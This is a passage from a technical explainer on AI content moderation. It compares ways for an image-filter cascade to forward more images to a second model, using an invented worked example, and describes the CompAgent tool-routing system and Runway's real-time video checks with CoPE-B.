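The next table extends the invented example, in which the filter also forwards 1% of the 99,000 safe images. It compares three ways to forward more images to the second model, each of which increases that model's work by about the same amount.

| First-stage rule | Images forwarded | Visible cases caught (of 800) | Context cases caught (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
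| Filter alone | 1,770 | 684 | 18 |
| Filter with a lower threshold | 10,732 | 713 | 36 |
| Filter, plus every image that contains text | 11,683 | 688 | 115 |
| Filter, plus a random tenth of the rest | 11,593 | 688 | 34 |

**Lowering the threshold** is the simplest change. Here it makes the filter forward 99% of the visible cases, 20% of the context cases and 10% of the safe images. It works well for a blurry nude that scored just below the old threshold, but does little for a threat written across a photograph of a front door, because a nudity filter is not designed to score that image higher than any other photograph of a front door. If the scores contain no information about context cases, the operator has to forward half of all images to recover half of those cases.

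**Routing by text** recovers far more context cases in this example because 60% of them are assumed to contain words, compared with 10% of other images. The advantage shrinks on a site full of memes, where most harmless images also contain words. The rule also fails when the harmful words are in a caption, unless the operator counts captions as text. KidsNanny's cascade includes such a rule. The operator has to run text detection on every image, which adds computation to the first stage.

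Operators can also route images by type. *CompAgent* describes a system in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, sorts each image into one of five groups: objects, people, text and symbols, images that need cultural or historical context, and images that need no special analysis. The model is instructed to choose by the kind of analysis an image needs, even if the image is completely safe. A harmless-looking photograph with words on it therefore goes to the text tools, whereas a filter that forwards only suspicious images would clear it.

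The model has to choose exactly one group. A photograph of a woman with a threat written across it belongs in at least two, and the wrong choice could leave out the text tool. This is less harmful than a miss in an ordinary cascade, because Claude still receives the image, the policy and the tools' results before making the final decision. Routing this way saves no money compared with a single call to Claude, because a large model processes every image twice and the tools cost extra.

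CompAgent's main version lets the model decide which tools to call, and one published example shows how this can go wrong. The image shows a hooded, masked person in front of a brick wall. An image-summary tool reported a small object, possibly a card, and LlavaGuard rated the image safe. Amazon's Rekognition listed a hoodie and, with 63% confidence, a can. Only SafeCLIP reported a knife, and it rated the image unsafe with 95% confidence. The model labeled the image "Unsafe" for criminal planning, citing the knife. Most of the tools had found no weapon, so the knife may well have been a mistake that the model should have discounted.

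**Random sampling** is the only one of the three remedies in the table that lets the operator measure what the filter misses. It looks like the weakest at finding unsafe images, since it catches only 16 more context cases than the filter alone. The filter clears 98,230 images, of which 220 are unsafe. A random tenth of them contains about 22 unsafe images, 18 of them context cases and 4 visible ones. If people label the sample and find those 22, the operator can estimate that the filter clears about 220 unsafe images, with a 95% range of roughly 130 to 310. That range implies that the filter forwards between 72% and 86% of unsafe images.

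The sample also shows that most of the misses involve words, which is a good reason to start routing by text. People need to label at least some of the sample, because the multimodal model would mislabel content it fails to recognize. A team can also use the sample to train the multimodal model on the kinds of images that the filter normally doesn't send it.

All three changes send about 10,000 more images to the second stage, most of them safe. If that stage wrongly flags 1% of safe images, false flags rise from about 10 to about 100. If it wrongly flags 25%, as LlavaGuard did on hard images, they would rise from about 250 to about 2,500, and the extra false flags would greatly outnumber the extra true ones.

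### Checking video while it streams

The operator of an ordinary video generator can check a whole clip before the user watches it, but a live system shows video as it creates it, which leaves less time for checks. Runway, a company that makes video generators, is preparing live models. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, September 2026) describes the checks that Runway designed and tested for them.

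The system first checks the user's prompt and any image or video supplied with it. If these pass, the stream starts, and the system sends frames to a multimodal model, which stops the stream if it finds prohibited content. Because single frames can be misleading, the system also checks the complete video before the user can download or share it.

Runway checks the frames with CoPE-B, a model from Zentropi. It has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for each token, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. A review takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check stopped most of the worst content. Borderline prompts sometimes got through, and the stream briefly showed prohibited content, such as bare female nipples, before it stopped.

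At 24 frames per second, half a second is 12 frames. An average doesn't show how long the slowest reviews take, and the user's exposure depends on both how often the system samples frames and how quickly it reviews them. McDowell reports the speed of the reviews but not their recall or false-positive rate.

Runway's system also differs from a cascade in that any of its three checks can block a video. In a cascade, both models have to flag an image, so the second model can correct the first one's false flags, but misses accumulate. In Runway's system, a later check can catch what an earlier one missed, so recall is at least as high as that of the best single check. But false alarms accumulate, as they do when a detector flags an image for any of several listed classes.
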